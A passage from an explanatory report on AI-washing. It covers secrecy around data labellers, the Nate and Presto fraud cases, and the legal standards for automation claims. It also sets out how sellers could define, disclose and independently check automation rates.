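The claim about credit is stronger. A worker who has spent two years correcting an AI assistant has useful experience, but may be forbidden to tell the next employer which product it was. Some secrecy is necessary to protect customers, whose pictures reviewers could otherwise discuss freely. But a confidentiality agreement could forbid workers to reveal what was in the pictures and still let them name the client and discuss their pay and hours. An agreement that forbids all of this protects the company as well as the customer.

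Secrecy also makes organising harder, though it isn't the only obstacle. People who work alone at home seldom meet their colleagues and may not know which company they are really working for. Workers who share an office have an advantage. More than 100 former workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. The industry is known for its confidentiality agreements, so their effort suggests that such agreements seriously hinder organising but don't always prevent it.

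Whether these jobs harm workers also depends on what else the workers could do. MIT researchers ran a randomised trial of Sama's training and jobs and found that people with access to both had higher employment and earnings, according to a company announcement summarised in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*. Sama had an interest in publicising this result, but random assignment is a good way to rule out that it had simply picked applicants who would have done well anyway.

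The trial is good evidence that such a job can be better than a young person's alternatives in Nairobi. It does not show whether the job was safe, or whether the workers got a fair share of what clients paid. A labeller can earn more than before and still develop insomnia from the material. The trial is also weak evidence about gig workers on other platforms, who may get neither training nor a regular salary.

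Disclosure alone does not seem to help workers much. After the Siri scandal, Apple gave customers a choice about human review, but this did not raise the reviewers' pay. After Sama's workers described what they saw through Meta's glasses, more than a thousand people lost their jobs. Meta in effect denied retaliation by citing Sama's standards as its reason, but workers elsewhere could easily conclude that talking to reporters is dangerous.

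Ending the secrecy would help most if workers also gained some protection, such as notice before a client leaves or the right to discuss their working conditions. Without such protections, a company can respond to bad publicity by changing suppliers.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

If a reviewer saw footage from Meta's glasses of a woman undressing at home, the woman could blame the wearer for leaving the glasses on, Meta for collecting the footage and failing to filter it, or Sama for how it handled the material. But she would first have to find out that a reviewer had seen her. Concealment makes this the hardest step, because someone who believes only software processed the footage will not look for a contractor.

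The reviewer who had to watch the footage faced a similar problem, because Sama and Meta could each say the other was responsible when a worker complained. Sama employed the staff who worked on Meta's AI, but everything except time tracking ran on Meta's systems, an interviewee called Grace told Tech Policy Press. Meta was therefore better placed to change what appeared on the screen, while Sama was better placed to offer counselling or move someone to other work.

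Former employees have brought cases against both Sama and Meta in Kenya (HapaKenya, 2026). In disputes over moderating Facebook posts, Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company that did not operate in the country. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 and let the cases proceed, without deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong.

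That ruling became more important when Sama began to liquidate, because former employees who win against a company with no money left may collect very little. Their compensation could then depend on whether a court also holds Meta responsible.

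## When a claim of automation breaks the law

It is usually legal for a company to have people do work that its customers attribute to software. The company gets into trouble when it misleads customers or investors about that work in a way that matters to them. The two best-documented American cases both concern statements to investors. They involve Nate, a shopping app, and Presto, which sold ordering systems to drive-through restaurants.

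### What the authorities have to prove

A start-up might sell automatic bookkeeping but have 50 clerks in Manila typing in every invoice, while its founder tells an investor that the software handles 95% of invoices without human help. In an American securities case, the authorities would have to show that the founder made this statement, that it was false, and that it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. For fraud, they would also need evidence that the founder knew the truth or recklessly ignored it.

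A founder who never mentions that clerks do some of the work may still break the law. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the best-known American rule against securities fraud, but that a half-truth can. The claim "Our software reads every invoice" could be accurate and still mislead an investor if a clerk then has to enter each one.

Some violations do not require intent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which brings civil cases, can act against a company that raised money with a false statement, even if the company was only careless. Prosecutors, who bring criminal cases, must prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt.

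Vague boasts that nobody can check, such as calling a product "revolutionary", are generally legal because no sensible investor relies on them. But anyone with access to the records can check the 95% figure. The term "AI-powered" falls somewhere in between. Zuberi, an SEC enforcement official quoted by DLA Piper (2025), said a key question is whether a company has real machine learning or has put an "AI" label on rule-based automation. A company could therefore mislead investors about its AI even if it has no hidden workers.

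Investors can also sue over claims about AI. Law360 (2025) counted 34 such class actions in the United States since 2023. Judges had ruled on early dismissal in nine of them, and those nine were no more likely to survive than other securities suits. In August 2026 a judge dismissed a suit against TELUS International over more than 30 statements, some of them about its AI. The judge found that the shareholder had not adequately alleged a misstatement that the law covers, or any intent to defraud, according to the company's own lawyers in Paul, Weiss' *TELUS International Wins Complete Dismissal of Securities Fraud Class Action* (2026).

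Investors who sued the data company Innodata alleged that thousands of low-wage offshore workers powered its operations, not the company's own AI (Law360, 2024). A court could check that allegation against payroll records.

### Nate and the "essentially zero" automation rate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app was supposed to let shoppers tap "buy" for an item on any retailer's website and have AI choose the size, fill in the addresses and confirm the order. Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre did this by hand (Department of Justice, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*).

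In February 2020, before the app's public launch, an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger for the app's "failure rate today", meaning how often a person had to step in. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger answered that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time. Over the five weeks after the exchange, this fund and another each invested $4 million.

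Saniger limited his answer to "the automation piece only" and assumed that Nate's users were typical of the whole world. The defence could argue that the figures described what the software might achieve. But the question was about human involvement "today", and an investor would be unlikely to guess from "93% to 97%" that the human share was close to 100%.

Nate raised about $34 million more in a round that closed in June 2021. Its presentation to investors described neural networks that could "transact on websites in the same way consumers do". On 11 June an employee confirmed to Saniger on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

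In October 2021 a deadly storm hit the Philippines and Nate set up another call centre, CBS News reported. Saniger also had engineers build "bots", programs that fill in forms on particular websites. He had previously dismissed these as "dumb bots" and told investors that Nate did not use them.

The bots soon completed a significant portion of orders without manual processing, so the automation rate was no longer zero. But the SEC also objects that an investor who expected AI that could buy from any shop would have been paying for something Nate did not have. This objection would stand even if the bots had replaced every worker, because a bot works only on sites its makers have trained it on. Saniger himself had told investors that bots crash whenever a shop changes its page.

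Prosecutors and the SEC also describe conduct that suggests intent. Saniger allegedly restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff that the figures were a trade secret. Engineers allegedly stood by during demonstrations to complete investors' test purchases, and they had a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders they were to process quickly. Start-ups keep figures confidential and rehearse demonstrations, but it is harder to find an innocent reason for secretly doing by hand what a demonstration is supposed to prove the software can do.

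According to the indictment, quoted in The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025), automation was "always the goal". Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. A sincere plan to automate may explain why a founder starts with human workers, but a claim that the product is already automated is still false if people are doing the work.

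In June 2022, The Information questioned Nate's use of AI. Nate could not raise more money after that. It closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything they had put in.

The authorities filed both cases in April 2025. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC wants a court to impose civil penalties, make him give up his gains and bar him from running listed companies. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is allowed to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

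By June 2026 no court had tested the evidence. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for 5 November, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). The SEC's case had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain. The law firm calls this the first case over AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement, so other companies would learn much more from a verdict than they have from the settlements.

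### Presto and the missing order takers

Presto Voice took spoken orders from drivers. In the version that used Presto's own technology, which the company began installing in September 2022, software turned the driver's words into text. A remote agent, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and typed the order into the restaurant's system. Software then read the confirmation aloud. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that this version needed an agent to enter every order.

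Presto nevertheless claimed in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the product eliminated human order taking. In January 2023 it also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If 100 drivers ordered, with agents abroad typing every order and restaurant staff stepping in for four, Presto could report 96% even though no order was automated.

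Presto's executives knew the terms were confusing. One of them complained in January 2023 that the company was advertising accuracy above 95% "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". This was an exaggeration, since the software did recognise the speech, but people processed every order.

Presto also misled investors about whose technology it was selling. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice system in use ran on software from another firm, Hi Auto, but Presto called it "our technology" in its filings. This would have been misleading even if Hi Auto's software had needed no human help.

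Presto corrected its account in stages, after it learned that the SEC was investigating:

| Date in 2023 | What Presto disclosed |
|---|---|
| 11 October | Off-site agents enter, review and correct orders, and Hi Auto's technology serves Presto's largest voice customer |
| 17 November | More than 70% of orders need an agent |
| 14 December | The 70% applies only to a few restaurants testing a newer version; at most locations with the original version, the figure is 100% |

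The November figure was misleading too. Readers would have concluded that software handled almost 30% of orders across the business, when at most of these restaurants it handled none by itself. According to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*, Presto had said as recently as August that its system "consistently takes over 95% of the orders without any human intervention". Although this was the plainest of the false statements, the SEC's list does not include it because the list ends in May 2023.

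In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but did not fine it. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC said it had considered the company's finances, cooperation and corrected disclosures, but did not say how much weight it gave each.

Presto probably avoided a fine because of its finances. Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares in August 2024, and in December the company sold its assets to a group led by Remus Capital (Mira, 2025, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*). A fine might mainly have reduced what was left for creditors. By contrast, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024 to settle charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI.

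Presto's corrections are a weaker reason for leniency. In 2026 an SEC official said the agency was not looking for companies that "make an honest mistake, and fix it" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update*). But Presto's executives had discussed the problem for months and changed nothing until the SEC began asking questions.

### The same claim with different consequences

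| | Nate | Presto |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 93% to 97% success, in answer to a question about human involvement | No human order taking, and more than 95% "non-intervention" |
| The truth, according to the SEC | People completed virtually all orders | Agents entered every order with the original version |
| Evidence that it was material | The investor had asked about it directly | An analyst misread the rates and said the truth would have affected the rating |
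| State of mind | Knowledge or recklessness, still unproven | Carelessness was enough |
| Who faced the case | The founder | The company |
| Result | No verdict as of June 2026 | Settlement without a fine |

The false statements are very similar, and the cases differ mainly in what the authorities set out to prove about intent. In the Nate case, they allege that one man knew the automation rate, hid it from his own staff and staged demonstrations. In the Presto case, the SEC chose a charge that required only carelessness, so it did not need to decide whether the executives meant to deceive anyone. The lack of a fraud charge does not clear them, and the internal messages suggest that the SEC might have had evidence to support one.

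American fraud rules apply both to private companies, such as Nate, and to companies listed on a stock exchange, such as Presto. A founder who misleads two venture capital funds can therefore face the same charges as one who misleads thousands of shareholders. A listed company must also ensure that its public filings are accurate, and the SEC found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for this.

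### Would Builder.ai's claims have broken the law?

Builder.ai made checkable claims, most importantly that "60% of the code is automated". Whether this was false depends partly on what "automated" means. If the figure counted reused code, as it did in 2019, it may have been arithmetically correct and still have misled people who thought AI was writing the code. The company explained the figure in a 2019 blog post, which would help its defence, but only in relation to people who had reason to read it.

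Duggal's 2018 statement that AI did most of the work looks more misleading given his own example, in which engineers needed five weeks to do the rest. But the Next Web (2019) quoted him mentioning 26,000 engineers along with that claim. Nate allegedly concealed that people did the work, while Builder.ai said that people did some of it and probably understated how much. Without records of working hours, a prosecutor would find an understatement much harder to prove than concealment. The usual five-year limit for a US wire fraud charge would also have expired for a statement made in 2018.

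The claims were probably material to investors, because the company's potential profits depended on its labour costs. Builder.ai's lawyers could reply that investors put in $250 million four years after the Wall Street Journal published the accusation. That is a fair point about those investors, but the legal test concerns a reasonable investor, who might have believed the company's denial. So far, no public evidence of intent is comparable to the Slack message or the restricted dashboard at Nate.

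A case about sales would be simpler, because prosecutors can compare reported revenue with contracts and bank records. Prosecutors brought this kind of case against Baba Nadimpalli, the founder of SKAEL, a start-up that sold AI "Digital Employees". They accused him of inventing revenue and customers, not of misrepresenting the AI, according to the Department of Justice's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes a similar emphasis on conventional accounting fraud in an indictment unsealed in April 2026. The records that prosecutors demanded from Builder.ai suggest they were interested in its sales too.

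### What customers can expect

Consumer law in the United States is stricter about when a company must have evidence. The company needs a reasonable basis for a factual advertising claim before publishing it. A firm that advertises "95% automatic" without having measured the rate has broken this rule, even if the true figure turns out to be 95%. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, does not have to show that the firm meant to deceive anyone.

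In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its AI worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said the tool was only 53% accurate in tests on general text.

Neither company was hiding workers. The FTC's case against Ring, the maker of home security cameras, is closer to the subject. In 2023 the agency alleged that Ring had given employees and contractors in Ukraine access to customers' private videos, and had used videos to train algorithms without proper consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. The complaint was about privacy and did not depend on whether Ring had described any of its features as automatic.

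In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. In doing so, the agency retreated from holding toolmakers responsible for what their users might do, but a company still needs evidence for what it says about its own product.

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans businesses from making misleading statements or leaving out information that a typical consumer needs to make a decision. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to rule on violations and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. It opened its first cases under these powers in November 2025, over online pricing and sales tactics.

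The Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded body, handles most complaints about individual British adverts. Advertisers must hold documents that support a factual claim before they publish it. If they cannot produce them, the authority usually rules that the advert must not appear again in the same form. It cannot fine anyone, so for a start-up that is about to change its slogan, the main risk from a ruling is bad publicity.

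The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits false information about a product's main characteristics, including how the seller provides it. "Our AI takes your notes" fits that description well if the company's two founders are taking them. The directive allows exaggeration that nobody would take literally, and a misleading claim breaks it only if the claim is likely to change what consumers do. A drive-through customer who gets the right burger may not care who typed in the order, but someone dictating a letter about an illness probably would care who typed it.

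A buyer's legal protection also depends on whether they count as a consumer. Under British and EU law, someone who orders an app for the family football team is a consumer, but someone who orders a dating app to run as a business is not, and has to rely on weaker rules on misleading advertising to businesses. Many of Builder.ai's customers would have been in that position. The FTC often treats small businesses as consumers.

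### Machines must identify themselves, but people need not

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to chatbots since August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. California has had a narrower rule since 2019, which forbids using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

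Few rules require companies to disclose that people are doing work presented as AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act would not have covered the founders of Fireflies when they sat in on meetings posing as an AI called "Fred", because there was no AI system. It also doesn't require a company to mention an employee who reads and approves a chatbot's replies. The company would have to tell users they were talking to an AI, which might make them more confident that no person was reading their messages.

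Ordinary consumer law still applies, so the company could not legally claim that the service involved no people. European privacy law also requires it to tell customers who receives their personal data, at least by category. But customers can't tell from an entry such as "support service providers" whether those providers employ people to read messages or only rent out computers. California's rules on remote drivers are a rare case of a state directly regulating the person working remotely.

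Nearly all AI products need people somewhere, so customers would soon ignore a label that disclosed every human contribution. That is a good reason not to require one, but it is a weak argument for products that collect intimate conversations or pictures. A duty to disclose only when a person may see or hear private material would cover M and Meta's glasses, but not work such as circling tomatoes in photographs of salads.

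American legislators have concentrated on call centres. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, is still a bill. It would require call centres to tell callers where the employee is and whether they are dealing with AI, and to transfer them to someone in the United States if they ask. Companies that moved call centres abroad would lose access to some federal grants and loans.

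The bill would help callers learn whether they are speaking to a machine or to a person in Manila. It is less suited to calls in which a person in Manila silently corrects the machine's words. The company could truthfully disclose that the caller was speaking to AI, and the caller would probably assume that no person was involved.

### When a layoff announcement misleads investors

A company that blames AI for job cuts is also making a claim to investors about its technology. David Shargel (2026), a lawyer at Bracewell, has warned that companies can face "serious repercussions" if regulators think they have misled shareholders in this way. The legal elements would be the same as for a claim about a product.

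The insurer that dismissed 80 of its 100 call-centre staff and then hired 30 cheaper workers abroad shows what might be material. If each of the 80 cost $50,000 a year and each replacement costs $15,000, the insurer saves $3.55 million a year in wages instead of $4 million, which is a trivial difference for a large insurer.

The claim about the chatbot matters more. Investors who believe it settles 80% of calls would expect the insurer to need 20 more people if calls doubled. If it settles only half, the insurer would need 50 more. An investor who is paying for the company's ability to grow cheaply has good reason to care about that difference, though handling calls would still be a small part of most insurers' business.

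American law protects companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts, such as "We expect AI to take over most of these calls by 2028", if the forecasts come with specific warnings about what could go wrong. The protection does not cover a false statement about the present, such as "Our chatbot now does the work of 80 people", which the insurer's call records could disprove. Many announcements of AI layoffs are closer to forecasts, so they may turn out badly wrong without being illegal.

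The company would be in a worse position if it cited AI to hide falling sales. Suppose it had lost a fifth of its customers and told investors that it needed fewer staff because of automation. The lie would conceal a drop in revenue, which almost any investor would consider important, and it would not matter much how well the chatbot worked.

Shargel points out that employees tend to know how much their employer really uses AI. This could make them useful witnesses, as the union members at Commonwealth Bank were when they reported that calls were rising. American employees who take such information to the SEC can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, if these exceed $1 million.

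## How to state and check a claim of automation

Nobody can judge whether "80% automated" is true without knowing what the 80% counts. Different honest ways of counting can give very different percentages for the same product, and a seller will usually advertise the highest.

### What "80% automated" can mean

Suppose a customer orders an app with ten features. Eight are standard, such as a log-in screen, and the app company has a library of old code for them. A programmer needs 20 hours to write each one by hand but 2 hours to fit the library version. The other two features are custom and take 92 hours each.

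| | Hours by hand | Hours with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard features | 160 | 16 |
| Two custom features | 184 | 184 |
| Total | 344 | 200 |

The company can truthfully call the app 80% ready-made, because eight of its ten features came from the library. But the work fell only from 344 hours to 200, a saving of 42%. The company could advertise a 90% saving by counting only the standard features. The automation rate by feature is zero, because a programmer worked on every feature.

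The company may not have used any AI either, because reusing old code does not require it. Reuse can still save a lot of time. In *#BuilderPromise*, its 2019 reply to the Wall Street Journal, Builder.ai said it had built a platform for the estate of the musician Miles Davis in a little over six weeks, then reused much of that code for another client and needed only five to seven days. Saving that much time is a good reason to hire a company with a large code library, but it is not evidence of AI.

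AI would make a bigger difference to the custom features. If a code generator halved the time they took, the whole app would need 108 hours and the saving would rise to 69%, though 80% of the features would still be ready-made. Builder.ai announced its generator about five years after Duggal claimed that AI had done 82% of an app. In *Codegen with Natasha*, the company called generating customisation code "the last step" in a plan that went back to its earliest pitches to investors.

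Builder.ai also said in its 2019 reply that about 1% of customers had specified and bought an app without speaking to anyone at the company before the project's first meeting. Another 5% to 7% had bought after a single video call. Yet the company said that software produced 100% of its prices and timetables. The ordering stage was therefore 100% automatic if you count calculations and about 1% automatic if you count customers. The 1% figure was much more useful for an investor estimating how many sales staff the company would need as it grew.

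### What a seller should report

The most important figure is the automation rate by task. The seller has to explain what counts as a task and what counts as completing it.

Intercom, a software company, sells an AI customer service agent called Fin. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate* defines the rate as the number of conversations Fin resolves divided by all customer support conversations. Dividing by all conversations is good practice, because it includes those that went straight to a person. But Intercom also counts a conversation as automated if an employee approves Fin's draft or gives Fin the answer, as long as Fin sends the reply. The rate could therefore be 100% even if employees had approved every draft.

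The word "resolved" also needs care. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a discussion started by a customer, bosbeest, Intercom explained that it bills a conversation as resolved when the user gets an answer and does not ask for more help. A conversation may therefore count as resolved even if the user gave up in frustration.

A seller can also change the denominator. In June 2026 Intercom stopped including in Fin's resolution rate conversations in which Fin was active but had no opportunity to answer, for example because the client had told it to pass that topic to an employee. Intercom illustrated the change with 1,000 conversations, of which Fin was active in 750, had the opportunity to answer 500 and resolved 250. The resolution rate rises from 33% (250 of 750) to 50% (250 of 500), but the automation rate stays at 25% (250 of 1,000). The new figure is a fair measure of how well Fin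 answers the questions it attempts, but a less careful seller could raise such a rate by sending the hard questions to people first.

The seller should also report human minutes per task, which is the total time people spend divided by the total number of tasks, including those done without human work. If two services both automate 90% of tasks, but the remaining tasks take a person 30 seconds each at one and 20 minutes each at the other, the second needs 40 times as much labour per task.

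The easiest way to inflate this figure is to leave out some of the people who do the work. Presto's "non-intervention" rate left out its agents abroad. In 2024, according to Restaurant Dive, Presto introduced a version called "Pure AI", which did not use those agents and passed orders it could not complete to restaurant workers. If Presto had counted only its own agents, it could have reported 100% automation while restaurant staff were still taking some orders. An accurate count includes the seller's employees, its contractors and the client's staff.

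Presto also changed the software's confidence settings so that it would run longer before a human stepped in. "We're just giving it more freedom," its interim chief executive, Gee Lefevre, said in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. A change like this raises the automation rate even if the software is no better, so the seller should publish the error rate too. An accuracy figure can't replace an automation rate, because it may include human work. In January 2022 a Presto executive wrote that the product could reach 95% accuracy or more "with humans", according to the SEC.

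Customers also need to know whether people act before the software starts, while the customer waits, or after the result is final. Reviews after the final result do not lower the automation rate, so a seller could keep its rate high by sending the software's answer immediately, calling it final, and having a person correct it an hour later. Sellers should therefore report later corrections too.

An automation rate should also come with the period and sample it was measured on. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* points out that resolving 85% of password resets is different from resolving 65% of all queries. Intercom has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the point is right. A seller can also pick its best month or simplest client, so it should give the dates, the number of tasks, the share of customers included and the name of whoever measured the rate. The SEC found that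 Presto had published rates supplied by Hi Auto without checking them independently.

Finally, the seller should state whether its demonstrations use the same software and staffing as the ordinary service. A buyer can test this by sending their own tasks at times they choose. They should use an account the seller won't recognise, since Nate allegedly kept a list of potential investors whose orders needed special attention.

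### A model disclosure

An invented app that reads receipts could put all this in one paragraph:

> Software reads your receipts. If a reading is uncertain, a person at our contractor in Manila sees the full image and corrects the entry before you get it. From July to September 2026, this happened with 12 of every 100 receipts across all customers. People also looked at 2 of every 100 finished receipts to improve the software. These reviews took a total of 9 minutes per 100 receipts. In a random check, 1 entry in 200 was wrong. You can turn off human review in Settings, but you will have to complete unclear receipts yourself.

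A customer can use this information to decide whether to photograph a medical bill. An investor can use it to work out that the automation rate is 88% and to estimate the labour cost of processing a million receipts.

"AI-powered" would describe both this app and one whose software only straightens the picture before a person types in every number. The phrase can still influence buyers. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that an AI label made people using a computer mouse expect to perform better but did not improve their performance.

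The term "human-assisted" at least reveals that people are involved, but it gives no checkable figure for how much of the work they do. Builder.ai could have used it whether its programmers did 5% of the work or 95%.

Presto changed its claim from over 95% of orders without "any human intervention" to "up to 95%" without "any restaurant staff intervention", according to Gizmodo. The new wording was more accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that workers abroad were entering orders. A better model is the statement in Presto's November 2023 filing, quoted by Business Insider, that over 70% of orders "require human agent intervention", if the seller also names the restaurants covered.

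### What outsiders can check

Customers and journalists rarely have access to a company's internal records, but they can look for signs of human work.

Response times can be a sign of hidden human labour. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) studied a telecoms company whose chatbot was secretly helped by employees, who took 50 seconds on average to reply. A tester could send a service 100 questions and plot the delays. If most answers arrive within two seconds but some take about a minute, people may be writing the slow ones.

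At Builder.ai, this test would have counted against the rumour that people were posing as the code generator, because the generator answered within a few minutes. Apps took weeks to deliver, which would have suggested that people were programming them, but the company already admitted that. The test wrongly suggests human work when an AI model spends a long time on a hard question. In a second experiment, Gnewuch and colleagues made a bot wait 50 seconds so that participants would believe a person had stepped in. A company could also hide its workers by delaying every reply.

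A tester can also use the service at three in the morning, or send a large batch of tasks at once with the seller's permission. A small team will fall behind, but software with enough computing power will not. Such testing would have revealed little at Builder.ai, because its outside programmers worked for companies in ten time zones. Overloaded servers and usage limits can also cause false alarms.

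Labour costs are harder to disguise, so another check is to divide a company's sales by the number of people who do the work. The auditor put Builder.ai's 2024 sales at about $50 million, or $50,000 to $100,000 for each of its 500 to 1,000 outside developers. That looks more like a programming firm than a company whose software does most of the work. But an investor who used the forecast of $220 million would have calculated $220,000 to $440,000 per developer, so the inflated sales also made the company look more automated than it was. This check gives a false alarm when a company employs many people for other reasons, as Builder.ai did with the 300 engineers who built its internal tools.

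Job advertisements can reveal what workers do. Builder.ai's own advertisements, however, would probably not have revealed most of its programmers, because more than 100 outside firms supplied them. An advertisement for "AI trainers" can also wrongly suggest that people are doing customers' tasks, when the trainers may only label data for future models.

Many companies that sell software to businesses publish a list of the other firms that process their users' data. If a supposedly automatic note-taking service lists a call-centre company, that is worth asking about, though the call centre might only answer billing questions. A list from Builder.ai could have named the outsourcing firms, but it could also have legitimately left them out, because a programmer can build a dating app without seeing any real user's data.

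Logs of human actions are the best evidence, though outsiders usually can't see them without the seller's cooperation. Builder.ai's tracker recorded programmers' hours against each task. A customer who saw the log for their own app could have calculated what share of the hours went on custom features. An auditor with all the logs could have tested the claim that "60% of the code is automated", but would also have needed to compare them with finished code and contractors' invoices, because padded timesheets would have exaggerated the human work.

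### Experiments on disclosure

Companies may worry that customers will leave if they learn about the workers. The telecoms experiment is the most direct test of this. Over two weeks in February 2019, Gnewuch and colleagues randomly assigned 8,966 customers to different versions of a chatbot called Lisa. Some versions warned customers at the start that a "human colleague" might read their message, some told them when a person stepped in, some did both, and some did neither. An employee took over whenever the software's confidence score was 0.95 or lower, which happened in 60.8% of chats.

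Customers who received only the warning at the start wrote longer messages, averaging 8.75 words instead of 7.12. The software could handle fewer of these messages, so employees sent 1.03 replies per chat instead of 0.74. They sent 1.26 when customers received both notices. The researchers estimated that disclosure increased the cost of the human work by 38% to 70%. Disclosure did not significantly change whether customers got their problems solved, though their messages were slightly more negative if they had received the warning.

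This is a real drawback of honesty, but it is probably smaller today because Lisa chose from prepared answers, while current language models have little trouble with full sentences. The experiment also suggests that if customers write differently when they know a person may be reading, the automation rate of a company that hides its workers may depend partly on customers not knowing about them.

A further experiment tested false claims about AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans to imagine a health insurer that paid less than they had expected. The insurer either claimed to use AI or denied it, and participants then learned whether it had used AI to calculate the payment. They rated the company from 1 to 7:

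| | Insurer used AI | Insurer did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to use AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| Denied using AI | 2.12 | 3.39 |

The insurer that falsely claimed to use AI scored 2.44, while the one that truthfully said it didn't scored 3.39. With about 100 people in each group, that difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The researchers conclude that falsely boasting about AI does no harm, because the boastful insurer scored about the same as one that truthfully claimed to use AI. But a company without AI can't truthfully make that claim, so its honest option is to say that it doesn't use AI. The difference may be smaller for products people like better than a disappointing insurance payment. The participants also never learned that hidden workers had read their medical records, which might have bothered them more than the missing AI.

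For some products, people seem not to care who did the work. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. An AI system designed some of the games alone, and people working with an AI coding agent designed the others. Players would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know which were which, and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that was not significant. Players who had not been told did no better than chance at telling the two apart, so the result cannot be explained by their having already guessed. But playing a game does not require anyone to reveal private information, so the result may not apply to a service that reads e-mails.

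Most other research is about people who admit to using AI, which is the opposite of hiding human labour. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that this admission reduced trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Adding that a person had reviewed the AI's work did not help. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Companies with hidden workers may face the same choice between losing a little trust now and losing more later, though these experiments did not test that.

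Disclosure sometimes increases trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers speculated about who or what had written research abstracts that had no disclosure. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy.

The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure reduced trust, though both made readers check sources more often. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the receipt app could use a single line beside the camera button to warn that a person may see the picture, with a link to the full paragraph.

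### Objections to disclosure

Companies often object that these figures are trade secrets. In its 2019 reply, Builder.ai said it could not discuss confidential technology with the Wall Street Journal on the record, partly because it was preparing patent applications. That is a fair reason not to explain how a neural network works, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of hours people spend on an app, which would not help a competitor copy the network. Builder.ai itself published the share of customers who bought without speaking to anyone.

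The figures could still help a competitor estimate the company's costs. A company worried about this could publish a range, such as "between 10% and 20% of receipts", and let an independent auditor check the exact number. Investors can see the exact number under a confidentiality agreement. Customers need less detail about costs, but they need to know whether a person may see their data.

Dating the figure mostly answers another objection, that automation rates change too quickly for a published figure to stay accurate. In 2026 Intercom reported that Fin's average resolution rate had risen every month and reached 67%. A company that can update its advertising whenever the rate improves can update its disclosure too. When it changes how the rate is defined, it should publish the old and new figures side by side for a while, as Intercom did on its standard dashboards for about a month.

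The strongest objection is that buyers care only about results. Builder.ai argued in 2019 that it was selling finished software at a guaranteed price, not AI. Someone who receives a working app on time may have no reason to care who wrote the code, and the computer game experiment supports this for simple products. But the telecoms customers behaved differently when they knew that people might read their messages, even though they were just as likely to get their problems solved. Investors also have to care who does the work, because they are paying for future profits.

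The objection is also hard to reconcile with the advertising. If buyers did not care how the work gets done, a company would gain nothing by telling them that AI does it.
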